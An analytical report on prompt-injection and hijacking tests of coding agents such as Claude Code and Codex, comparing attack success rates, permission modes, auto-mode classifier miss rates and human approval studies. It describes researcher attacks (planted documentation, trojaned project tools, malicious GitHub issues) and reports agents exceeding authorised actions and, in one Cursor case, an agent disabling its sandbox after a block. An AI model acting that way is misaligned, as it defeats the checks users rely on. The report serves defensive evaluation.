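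| Shade coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 200 | Almost 100% | 57.5% |

The formula is only slightly off for Opus 4.5 after ten attempts but badly wrong after 100. By then the attacker had succeeded in most of the vulnerable cases but had failed every time in more than a third of all cases. The formula is also wrong for Opus 4.8 in coding. At a success rate of 7.03% per attempt, it predicts that 200 attempts would succeed at least once in all 40 scenarios, but the model withstood every attempt in 17 of them.

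Readers therefore cannot convert a single-attempt rate from one test into a 15-attempt rate and compare it with the rate from another test. Tests also differ in what they count as an attempt. The 2026 benchmark has about 40 attacks per scenario, and its 15 attempts are most likely 15 different attacks from this set. This simulates an attacker who works through a ready-made list without learning from failures.

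### Shade and the fixed attack budget

Shade is meant to simulate a more capable attacker. It combines automated search, reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attacks) and techniques from human attackers, including participants in Gray Swan's competitions. The tester fixes the number of attempts, commonly at 200 per scenario, because a longer search will usually succeed in more scenarios.

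In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports coding results for four Claude models with extended thinking, both with and without the probes that scan tool results.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios beaten (of 40) | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 | 0.09% | 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 | 0.41% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
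| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 | 2.09% | 15 |

The improvement since Opus 4.8 is much clearer here than on the shared benchmark. The order of the three newer models is less certain. Shade succeeded against Mythos 5 in three more scenarios when the probes were on than when they were off. Probes are unlikely to help an attacker, so a difference of that size is probably chance.

A low attack success rate in coding does not guarantee a low rate elsewhere. In Anthropic's browser test, professional attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 without safeguards, compared with 0.45% for Shade in coding. The attackers and scenarios both differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to browsing alone. Still, a single overall figure for a model's resistance would hide such differences.

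Anthropic's coding test is only partly a measure of resistance to adaptive attackers, although Anthropic presents it as one. The attacker trained on the 40 scenarios against earlier models, and Anthropic then used it on the newer models in the same scenarios. Training on the test scenarios helped the attacker, but the newer models may have had an advantage because it had trained against older ones. Anthropic does not say whether the attacker kept learning during its 200 attempts. In the computer-use test, the attacker trained directly on the test cases, and Anthropic mentions no transfer from older models.

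The best check would be to let skilled people attack the new model itself. Earlier system cards included results from a live bug bounty of this kind, but Anthropic was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published that model's system card.

Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker does not know the victim's setup and risks detection with every attempt. This argument is fair for attacks on one particular company but weaker for widely sold coding agents, because an attacker can buy the same product and practise in private with little risk of detection. The practice setup will differ from the victim's, so some attacks that work in practice runs will fail against the victim. But an attacker who plants text in a popular project may reach many developers and needs only some of them to be vulnerable.

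Opus 5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic's *Announcements* list two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, from 9 November. The coding rates above are for the generation that Trajectory Labs tested and may overstate the risk with current models.

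### Why fixed attacks flatter a defence

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, made the case for adaptive testing in October 2025. Researchers had been publishing defences together with low success rates for known attacks, in some cases 0%. Nasr and colleagues got past such defences with attacks that adapted to each one. The attacker has an advantage because the defender must commit to a design, which the attacker can then study for weaknesses. A test that uses only older attacks doesn't measure how well a defence withstands an attacker who has studied it.

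Reflection's report on its open-weight model Beam contains results from both methods. For the fixed test, Reflection planted one message impersonating the user in tool results in 949 episodes of one benchmark and 560 of another. The attack succeeded against Beam in 3.1% of episodes on the first benchmark and 3.6% on the second. When Reflection added a short standing instruction to treat tool results as data and ignore any commands in them, the rates fell to 0.3% and 0%, with almost no effect on how often Beam completed its ordinary tasks. The same instruction produced larger drops in more vulnerable models. For Inkling 1T, it lowered the success rate on the larger benchmark from 43.4% to 1.1%.

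The test used a single message and gave the attacker no chance to adapt it to the new instruction, so these results are not enough to conclude that a few lines of text nearly solve the problem.

Reflection also commissioned Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, using 85 recorded sessions from coding and personal agents. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but Reflection reports, in a summary of this test and several on other kinds of harm, that a persistent search could find a working attack in most scenarios. The two methods used different scenarios and harnesses, and Shade had up to 200 attempts while the fixed message had one, so adaptation cannot explain the whole difference. Running Shade on the fixed test's scenarios, with and without the standing instruction, would show how much of the apparent protection remains against adaptive attacks.

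High success rates for adaptive attacks can also be misleading. Maloyan and Namiot quote several from earlier studies in their January 2026 survey. Each was measured against a particular defence and model, with a particular attack budget, and all predate Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. An attack that nearly always defeats a research prototype is good evidence that the prototype does not work, but its success rate against Claude Code or Codex could be different, because they combine newer models with permission rules, reviewers and sandboxes that the prototype may not have had.

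## What results under different permission modes show

Most of the academic and adaptive tests ran without an action classifier or a human reviewer, so they measured little beyond the model. A tester who wants to know what the checks add can run the same attacks twice, once in an unrestricted mode and once in a checked mode. If the model, attacks and tasks stay the same, any difference too large to be chance comes from whatever the checked mode switches on:

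**Share of attacks stopped = 1 − (ASR in checked mode ÷ ASR in unrestricted mode)**

With transferred attacks, this share may flatter the checks, since an adaptive attacker would rewrite the text to get past them.

### Codex and Claude Code with and without checks

In the Trajectory Labs test, 137 of 720 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Full Access mode and 42 in Auto-review. Auto-review therefore stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. It almost certainly helped, but the 69% is a rough figure. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 57% to 78%. If each scenario always ended the same way in a given mode, the estimate would be based on roughly 14 vulnerable scenarios, ten of which Auto-review made safe, and the interval would widen to about 42% to 92%.

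Claude Code had too few successful attacks for the same calculation to show whether auto mode adds protection. About two attacks in 2,160 succeeded in bypassPermissions and none in auto mode. If auto mode added no protection, each success would have been equally likely in either mode, so there would be a one in four chance of both occurring in bypassPermissions. Even if auto mode stopped 69% of attacks, as Codex's checks did, a tester would need about 23,000 independent attempts in each mode for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

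The unguarded Claude models resisted nearly every attack, so comparing them with guarded ones doesn't illustrate defence in depth, although Anthropic presents it that way. The results also don't support a comparison of the two vendors' reviewers, because Codex's checks had about 137 otherwise successful attacks to stop and Claude Code's had about two.

Anthropic's coding test with Shade better shows the effect of one layer, the probes that scan tool results. They cut the attack success rate against the older Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, a fall of about 70%. Anthropic could measure this because the attacks worked often enough on that model. It has published no equivalent figure for the action classifier.

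### What else changes with the mode

The 69% also can't be credited to Codex's reviewer agent alone, because moving from Full Access to Auto-review restores the sandbox too. In Claude Code, by contrast, moving from bypassPermissions to auto mode adds the classifier and the probes but doesn't further limit what a command can reach.

In the 42 attacks that still succeeded in Auto-review, the reviewer may have approved the harmful action, or Codex may never have submitted it for review. OpenAI would need a better reviewer to fix the first problem and would need to send more actions for review to fix the second.

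The choice of baseline can even reverse the reviewer's apparent effect. Auto-review restricts the agent compared with Full Access, but it gives the agent more freedom than a sandbox that refuses every request to leave it, because some commands that would have failed at the boundary now run. OpenAI uses the second comparison when it describes Auto-review as expanding what Codex can do without a person. Against that baseline, even a very good reviewer could at best leave the risk from shell commands unchanged. A third run of the Trajectory Labs scenarios, with the sandbox on and approval requests disabled, would have separated the sandbox's effect from the reviewer's.

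OpenAI doesn't rely on the reviewer alone for its own staff either. Its published configuration turns on Auto-review and requires Codex to stay in a sandbox, which rules out Full Access.

For similar reasons, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode but not Codex's reviewer. In Codex's default sandbox, most of the harmful actions in the paper's benchmarks would have stayed inside the workspace and never reached the reviewer. A matched comparison would have required changing the sandbox policy, so it would not have tested Codex as people normally use it.

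In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing layers separately. They ran one model, GLM-5.2, in six harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, and switched nine kinds of security setting on and off. Across 23 coding tasks and 2,500 trials, they used programs to check whether the agent had finished the task and whether the attack had worked.

Automatic approval raised the attack success rate from 29.2% to 95.6%, though the agent also completed more of its tasks. Cutting off the network lowered the attack success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but task completion fell by 24.5 percentage points. Read-only mode lowered the attack success rate from 8.3% to 0.8%, and task completion fell by 34.0 points. The starting rates differ too much to rank the settings by how far they reduced attack success, since read-only mode could have lowered it by 8.3 points at most.

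These results show that changing the settings within a harness can make a very large difference, which qualifies IssueTrojanBench's conclusion that the choice of harness made almost no difference when agents acted autonomously. However, the 29.2% probably doesn't represent careful human review. In an automated trial, an agent that asks for approval may get no answer, which stops the attack and often the task too.

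*HarnessSecurity-Bench* also shows that permission modes can't be reliably matched by name. Zhu, Huang and colleagues define auto-approve as any mode that skips some or all confirmations, so the label could cover both Claude Code's auto mode and bypassPermissions. For Codex, their auto-approve setting changes only the approval policy, whereas Full Access also removes the sandbox.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

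Trajectory Labs did not test manual approval, so its results can't show whether auto mode is safer than a person reading each permission prompt. Anthropic's evidence on that comparison comes from other sources.

Its most quoted figure is that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were safe. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they read plans more closely. But users can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, which is rarely a reason to reject a routine test command.

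Anthropic tested attention more directly in a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%).

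Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The remaining cells follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people to catch too. Adding one of these testers as a second check behind auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

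How far this applies to working developers depends partly on who the testers were. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text, while the chart that Willison reproduces labels them developers, and neither describes their experience with Claude Code or shell commands. They worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Someone with a production password on their machine has more reason to read the permission prompt, but people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. These effects are hard to estimate, but auto mode would still be well ahead if developers on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

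The 89% is less certain than a sample of 1,053 suggests, because Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the test used. If the test had used ten commands about equally often, and auto mode had missed one of them nearly every time, the result would have been close to 90%, and a different ten could produce a noticeably different rate. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for either side, and a reviewer who refused everything would have caught 100%.

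Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the decline, but some of it may come from differences between testers, since those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked quickly. Placing the dangerous prompt at random within each session would help separate the two effects, but Anthropic does not say whether the vendor did this.

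### Harm in flagged production sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At a severity of 7 or more, which covers harm such as deleting rows from a production database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

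These sessions had real stakes, which the tester study lacked. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the risk to a user depends on all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the pipeline flagged 100 in manual mode and 300 in auto mode. The published rates would then mean about six serious cases in manual mode and seven in auto mode, so the modes would be about equally risky. If the pipeline had flagged the same number in each mode, auto mode would be less than half as risky. Anthropic publishes neither the number of flagged sessions nor the total, so outsiders can't tell which scenario is closer to the truth.

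Users also chose their own mode, because auto mode was optional at the time. Developers may have kept manual approval for work on live systems, where serious harm is more likely however commands are reviewed. Or they may have used auto mode for longer and more ambitious tasks, which would make its lower rate more impressive.

Even with manual approval, many commands in these sessions may have run without the user approving them. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that allows some shell commands without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, so some of its advantage could come from that rather than from the classifier's judgement. A user who never created such a rule would gain less from switching.

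Errors by the grading model could also have made auto mode look safer. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that in most of the misses the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would record the action as requested and leave it out of the 2.4%. Manual sessions were not filtered by the classifier, so the same error would probably remove a smaller share of their harmful actions. Having people grade a sample of sessions without knowing the mode would show whether this happened.

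None of these results separate injection from accidents. The tester study and the flagged sessions support replacing inattentive manual review with auto mode, but the case is much weaker for someone who reads every command. Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for careful reviewers, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

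### Tests of the classifier alone

A classifier's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that it allows. Unlike the attack success rate, it doesn't measure how often the model proposes such actions. When Anthropic first published miss rates, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, many of them disguised.

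The 17% corresponds to about nine of the 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Harmful actions that nobody noticed are therefore missing, and those might also be the hardest for a classifier to catch.

Part of the miss rate comes from a deliberate choice to reduce interruptions. The classifier's quick first stage missed only 6.6% of the real cases and 1.8% of the synthetic ones, but it flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. A slower second stage re-examines everything the first stage flags. It cuts false alarms to 0.4% but lets through some of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

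A later two-week pilot by Apollo Research tested whether Anthropic could improve the classifier. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier had to decide whether to block them. Both organisations call this "injecting", which could be confused with prompt injection. Apollo added harmful behaviour to the session records, whereas a prompt injection has to make the agent behave harmfully.

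Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks Apollo held out, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the held-out attacks are the better test. Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for them, but the changes it describes allow an estimate. If the old version had also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, the new version would miss half of those, plus 2% of the 88% that the old version caught, or about 7.8% in total. The improvement therefore seems to have carried over almost fully to new attacks.

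Apollo Research's short account of the pilot, *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), gives no rates, so the numbers come only from the client. It does describe a problem that affects any such rate, that of deciding when a monitor should step in. An agent might write a harmful line of code at one step and publish it at another. If the monitor allows the first step, a tester who expected a block there will count a miss, while a tester who looks only at the second step may count a success.

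### Ambiguous requests in AmPermBench

The highest published miss rate for auto mode comes from academics with no stated connection to Anthropic. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to clean up code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they covered and how important the system was. One of the vaguest was just a remark that a stale job "could use attention". For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

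Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones, a miss rate of 81.0%:

| Actions | Unsafe actions | Unsafe and allowed | Miss rate | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% | 0 of 42 |
| Actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 22 of 69 |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 22 of 111 |

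The file edits are partly a product of the test environment. Ji and colleagues represented jobs and stored files as entries in project files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting something, it edited the entry directly, without review. On a real computing cluster, editing a local list would not normally cancel a job. But some teams control live infrastructure through files in a repository, where an unreviewed edit could change running systems.

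The 70.3% is harder to explain away, because the classifier reviewed all of those actions. It probably lacked the information it needed, since auto mode withholds the tool results that would have shown who owned a job or which system a service belonged to. If the user asks to cancel "my stale job" and the agent tries to cancel a colleague's job, the command looks ordinary without that context. The extra facts that Anthropic added after the Apollo pilot might help in such cases, but Ji and colleagues ran their test in April, before Apollo published its account.

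They also ran the same model in both modes. It completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely in bypassPermissions and 42 in auto mode. Safe completions rose from 14 to 19 on tasks that involved restarting services and fell from seven to six on those that involved deleting stored files. With one run per task, a net difference of four could easily be chance. The classifier blocked 27 unsafe actions but barely changed the final result, because a task counts only if the agent finishes it without doing anything unauthorised.

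A Claude Opus model labelled each action as safe or unsafe, using the fixed rule and the full conversation. A person who checked 50 of these labels agreed with 44. Grading errors of that size can't explain a miss rate of 70% or 81%. Ji and colleagues warn against applying their rates to everyday use, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

### Why one miss rate cannot replace another

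Auto mode's published miss rates run from 5.7% to 81.0%:

| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after strengthening | Not published | 7% |
| Commands swapped into testers' prompts | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of Claude exceeding its authority | 52 | 17% |
| AmPermBench, actions the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70.3% |
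| AmPermBench, all unsafe actions | 142 | 81.0% |

The versions differ, but the kind of action probably matters more. The classifier does best when the danger is clear from the command itself, as with sending a password to an unknown website, which looks wrong whatever the user asked for. It does worst when the danger depends on facts or intentions outside the command. Deleting a branch, for example, may be right or wrong depending on whose branch it is and what the user meant by "clean up".

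Auto mode can allow a tool call it would otherwise block if the user asks for it. *Ajar* (2026), a benchmark of defences for agents, tests auto mode by getting the model to propose particular tool calls. It reports that auto mode blocked some of these calls when the instruction was in the system prompt, but allowed all of them when the same instruction was in the user's message. This is largely how auto mode should work, since users are entitled to ask for risky things. But it means that a test where the user requests the harmful action provides almost no evidence about injection, where the user has requested something else.

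Many injections are probably easy cases. In the date-parsing example, uploading the settings file has nothing to do with the bug. But an attacker can choose a less conspicuous action. Wu and colleagues took a project's own tool, such as a deployment program, and hid code in it that deleted or overwrote files. They then tested requests to run the tool, so the command was exactly what the user had asked for. In auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm. The rate fell to 6.9% when they replaced the built-in classifier with their own system, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the environment and reviews its effects.

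Wu and colleagues built both this benchmark and the winning system. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier in place of Anthropic's model, so the 62.7% doesn't measure the auto mode that customers use. The weakness doesn't depend much on the model, though, because a reviewer that is given only a command's text often can't determine what the program behind it will do. The malicious package in Willison's example exploits the same weakness.

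Multiplying the 0.09% success rate in bypassPermissions by one of these miss rates would underestimate the risk of injection in Claude Code if the attacks that succeed against the model are also better than average at getting past the classifier. That may well be true of attacks that disguise their harmful action as part of the user's task.

A miss rate for single actions can also understate the risk over a whole session, because a blocked agent can try again. If a hijacked agent made three different attempts, each with an independent 7% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 20% of the time. Auto mode returns control to the user after three consecutive blocks, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

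To measure the miss rate for injections, a tester would need many sessions in which planted text had already hijacked the agent. Anthropic's newest models produced about two such sessions in the Trajectory Labs test. Running an older or weaker model in Claude Code with Anthropic's current classifier would produce far more. The tester could then see how much the classifier protects users when the model fails by measuring the share of hijacked sessions that still ended in harm.

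## Individual attacks reported by researchers

Hijacked sessions were rare in the Trajectory Labs test, but researchers who work on one product until an attack succeeds can hijack sessions much more often. In August 2026, two researchers separately published attacks that succeeded more than half the time against Opus 5 in Claude Code's auto mode.

### What one successful attack proves

One confirmed successful attack refutes any claim that attacks never work. It shows that the agent was vulnerable, at least in the version and settings the researcher used.

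The success rate in such a report is much less informative than one from a prepared set of scenarios. Suppose a researcher tries 50 ideas once each, abandons the 49 that fail, and then runs the remaining one five times with four successes. The published rate is 80%, but including the 49 failures makes it four in 54, or about 7%. Neither figure estimates a developer's risk, which also depends on how many attackers plant such material and where. Researchers who find nothing seldom publish, so the reported attacks are not a representative sample of everything people have tried.

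The success rate does measure how reliable the finished attack is. An attacker can target a single chosen victim if the attack works most of the time, but needs a great many victims if it works only once in a thousand attempts.

### Rehberger's attack on Opus 5

wunderwuzzi, whose real name is Johann Rehberger, published the better known of the two attacks on 26 August. A request to summarise a website ended with Claude Code running the attacker's code on the user's computer. In his demonstration the code only opened the Calculator app, but a real attacker could have chosen something harmful.

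Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts for the main attack and for two configurations of a second version. Two weeks earlier, veganmosfet's *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (2026) reported a different attack on the same model in the same mode, with Sonnet 5 as the action classifier.

| Attack on Opus 5 in auto mode | Successful runs | Exact 95% interval |
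|---|---|---|
| Rehberger, main attack | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Rehberger, second version, one configuration | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Rehberger, second version, other configuration | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| veganmosfet | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

An exact interval contains every true rate that is reasonably consistent with the count. For example, if an attack's true success rate were 15%, three or more successes in five runs would occur less than 3% of the time. The intervals are too wide to show which attack was the most reliable. Rehberger calls his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Adlam similarly points out in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that five runs are enough to establish that an attack worked, but not to estimate a reader's own odds.

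Even a 15% success rate, the bottom of the range, would be serious, because the attack would compromise about 15 of every 100 developers who made the same request under the same conditions.

### Why zero successes in 720 is still possible

Rehberger chose his target because Anthropic had published a 0% attack success rate for Opus 5 in auto mode. His result does not conflict with Anthropic's, because his attack was not among the 72 scenarios tested. If it had been included and its true success rate were 15%, ten runs would have had about an 80% chance of producing at least one success. At a true rate of 60%, at least one success would have been almost certain.

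A sample of 72 attacks can easily miss an uncommon kind. If one in 100 attacks that Trajectory Labs might have written were as effective as Rehberger's, a random sample of 72 would contain none of them about half the time. Trajectory Labs also reused attacks it had developed against an older Claude model, while Rehberger built his for Opus 5 in auto mode.

Including his attack would barely have changed the average either. Ten of his 15 runs across the three variants succeeded, and adding a 73rd scenario with that success rate would have raised the overall figure from zero to about 0.9%. But a skilled attacker who targets a particular developer will use the best attack available, so the average over a test set is a poor measure of that developer's risk.

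### Anthropic's reply and its public claims

Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative" and did not treat it as a vulnerability to fix. The Next Web reports that the company told him the behaviour was working as designed. He paraphrased its reply as saying that auto mode exists for convenience and that its "best-effort classifier" does not guarantee security.

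Crosley also attributes to Anthropic the view that the real security boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on network access, but The Next Web presents this as Rehberger's own argument. Anthropic had not commented publicly when The Next Web published its article, so the details of its reply come from Rehberger's account.

Anthropic's staff had sounded more confident in public. According to Rehberger, Boris Cherny of Anthropic posted that layered defences could reduce the success rate of unseen injection attacks to about zero. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the rate "drops to ~0" with all layers in place.

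In its August announcement, Anthropic wrote that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It did not advise them to run auto mode in a sandbox or container. In its October update, it told users that safe actions go ahead and risky ones are blocked, without repeating the caution.

These statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a classifier can stop every attack in a test and still offer no guarantee, but they encourage different behaviour. A developer who hears that attacks succeed approximately 0% of the time has little reason to set up a container, whereas the reported reply makes one essential whenever the agent handles untrusted material. Rehberger calls these mixed messages. Crosley thinks both positions can hold, but that Anthropic should not have marketed the figure as a property of the product.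 Anthropic could remove most of the confusion by publishing its advice on isolation next to the figure.

### Whether this was prompt injection

Willison first discussed Rehberger's attack as a challenge to auto mode's protection against prompt injection. On 30 August he accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. He now describes the attack as "more of a confused environment attack", meaning that the attacker sets up the agent's environment so that an ordinary action causes harm.

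Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, made similar objections. One called the attack a trojan (malicious software disguised as something harmless) tailored to Claude's habits. Another argued that it would work just as well in manual mode, or on a person who received the same files. Rehberger takes a broader view of hijacking, in which an attacker only needs to make the harmful route look like a good way to finish the task and doesn't have to tell the model what to do.

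If indirect prompt injection means planted instructions, the critics are right about the harmful step. The distinction affects which defences can help. A probe that looks for hijacking attempts may find no suspicious command, and training a model to disregard instructions in tool results doesn't teach it to distrust its environment. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the tool results that could reveal where the files came from. A container with restricted network access limits the damage whether or not the attack counts as prompt injection.

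Manual approval would probably not have helped much, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, and the commands in this attack looked ordinary. So Rehberger's result is weak evidence that auto mode is worse than human review. In a few runs, however, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious process, but auto mode blocked the cleanup command, which a user following the session might have approved.

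### What a benchmark misses if it counts only obeyed instructions

A benchmark whose scenarios all contain a planted instruction will not test an attack like Rehberger's. Even a benchmark that included such an attack might not count it as successful. Zhao and colleagues require that the injected text affect the agent. If a tester took this to mean that the agent must obey the text, Rehberger's successful runs would score zero even though the attacker's code had run. The runs would count if the tester accepted any influence from the attacker's material.

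Some leaks in *Beyond the Payload* occurred even though the agent had not read the poisoned file. Zhu and colleagues counted these leaks because they scored the outcome. Counting only obeyed instructions would also exclude them.

Scoring by outcome also has difficulties. Adlam notes that a process started during Rehberger's attack could keep running after the conversation ended, so a tester who stops recording at the agent's final answer could miss later harm. A tester who counted every blocked command as a successful defence would also credit auto mode for blocking Claude's attempt at cleanup.

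It would be most informative to report the share of runs that ended in harm, and then how many of those runs had the agent obeying an injected instruction. Users mainly need the first number, while developers who build probes or train models to resist injection need the second, because it indicates how much of the harm those defences could prevent.

### One attack on two vendors' products

In July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published *Exploit Brief*, which describes an attack closer to ordinary prompt injection. When an agent was asked to check a software library for security problems, planted documentation misled it into running a malicious program. The researchers designed the attack for Claude Code, where it worked in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. It also worked unchanged against Codex in Auto-review with GPT-5.5.

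Sonnet 5 is also one of the three models with no successful attacks in the Trajectory Labs test, which used Claude Code 2.1.205. The newest version AI Now tested, 2.1.199, was only slightly older. AI Now had already published a successful attack on Sonnet 5 in auto mode before Anthropic announced the results.

In ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*, Roey Eliyahu, chief executive of Salt Security, argues that an attack that works unchanged across two vendors and four models reveals a structural property of coding agents, not a bug that a patch could fix. The transfer does suggest a shared weakness, as did the Gray Swan attacks that beat Opus 4.5 and then worked widely on other models. But AI Now gives no success rates for the four models. The attack might have worked nearly every time on one and rarely on another, so the finding can't be used to rank Claude Code against Codex.

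The consequences could also differ between the products. AI Now did not try to break out of a sandbox. Codex's standard sandbox would have limited what the malicious program could do, unless Auto-review had approved running it outside the sandbox. It could have done much more damage on an unprotected computer.

AI Now warns against relying on sandboxes alone and cites two published vulnerabilities in Claude Code's sandbox. This qualifies the advice to treat isolation as the boundary, because a sandbox is also software that needs testing and repair. An imperfect sandbox is still worthwhile, because an attacker would have to find a second flaw to escape it.

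### Flaws in the harness

Researchers from the security firm Novee looked for weaknesses outside the model and found flaws in how three vendors' agents ran automated work in the vendors' own repositories. One malicious GitHub issue could start an attack. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports on their presentation at the Black Hat security conference in August.

| Product | Demonstrated result | Vendor's response |
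|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Code execution and stolen credentials | Several patches and an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Stolen credentials and a possible route to downstream users | A severity rating of 10 out of 10 and a change to how the tool decides what to trust |
| Codex | Planted instructions that persisted between stages of a workflow | Changes to OpenAI's repository and a warning in its documentation |

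An attack success rate is a poor measure of these flaws, because an attack that exploits a faulty permission rule may work every time until the vendor fixes the rule and never afterwards. It is more useful to report which versions and configurations are vulnerable and how quickly the vendor responds. A better model might decline to start some of these attacks, but others could still exploit the faulty rule.

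According to Underhill, the researchers warned that other organisations with multi-stage Codex workflows like OpenAI's might still be vulnerable, because OpenAI had changed only its own workflow.

### Fixes and replications since September

Anthropic tightened auto mode in early September. Crosley reports that Claude Code 2.1.257 stopped automatically approving some attempts to evade network controls or obtain cloud credentials, and began asking before the first file read outside the working directories. Anthropic doesn't claim in the release notes that either change stops Rehberger's attack.

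Nobody appears to have published a replication of that attack, on the original version or a later one. Rehberger restricted access to his test website so he could reuse it, so an exact repeat would need his help. Repeating veganmosfet's attack would also be useful. Running either attack a hundred times in each of auto, bypassPermissions and Manual modes would give a far narrower interval and show whether the permission mode matters.

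Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* reports that Noma Labs found another harness flaw, which could let a malicious file steal a developer's credentials through the desktop app's preview pane. Anthropic rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10 for severity. Anthropic's first patch was incomplete, and a later release closed the remaining route.

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes related flaws the firm Forever Security found in the built-in browsers of five coding products. Cursor and GitHub Copilot have fixes, but Codex and Microsoft's VS Code were still vulnerable on 29 October. Anthropic declined Forever's report because users are asked to confirm that they trust a project before opening it, but accepted a report that Noma filed one day later. A vendor's decision to decline a report is therefore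 not reliable evidence that the weakness is harmless.

In the Cursor case, when the sandbox blocked the attacker's command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the malicious page contained no instruction to do so. A sandbox that the agent can disable offers much weaker protection than one that only the user or an administrator controls.

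## Whether the results allow vendors to be ranked

Researchers have hijacked both Claude Code and Codex, but the vendors' own reports are little help in judging which is harder to hijack. VentureBeat compared what four companies disclosed about prompt injection in the spring of 2026 and found that no two disclosures matched. Anthropic covered four kinds of agent use, OpenAI covered only connectors (links to outside services), Google moved the subject to a separate safety document, and Meta published no report on its closed model.

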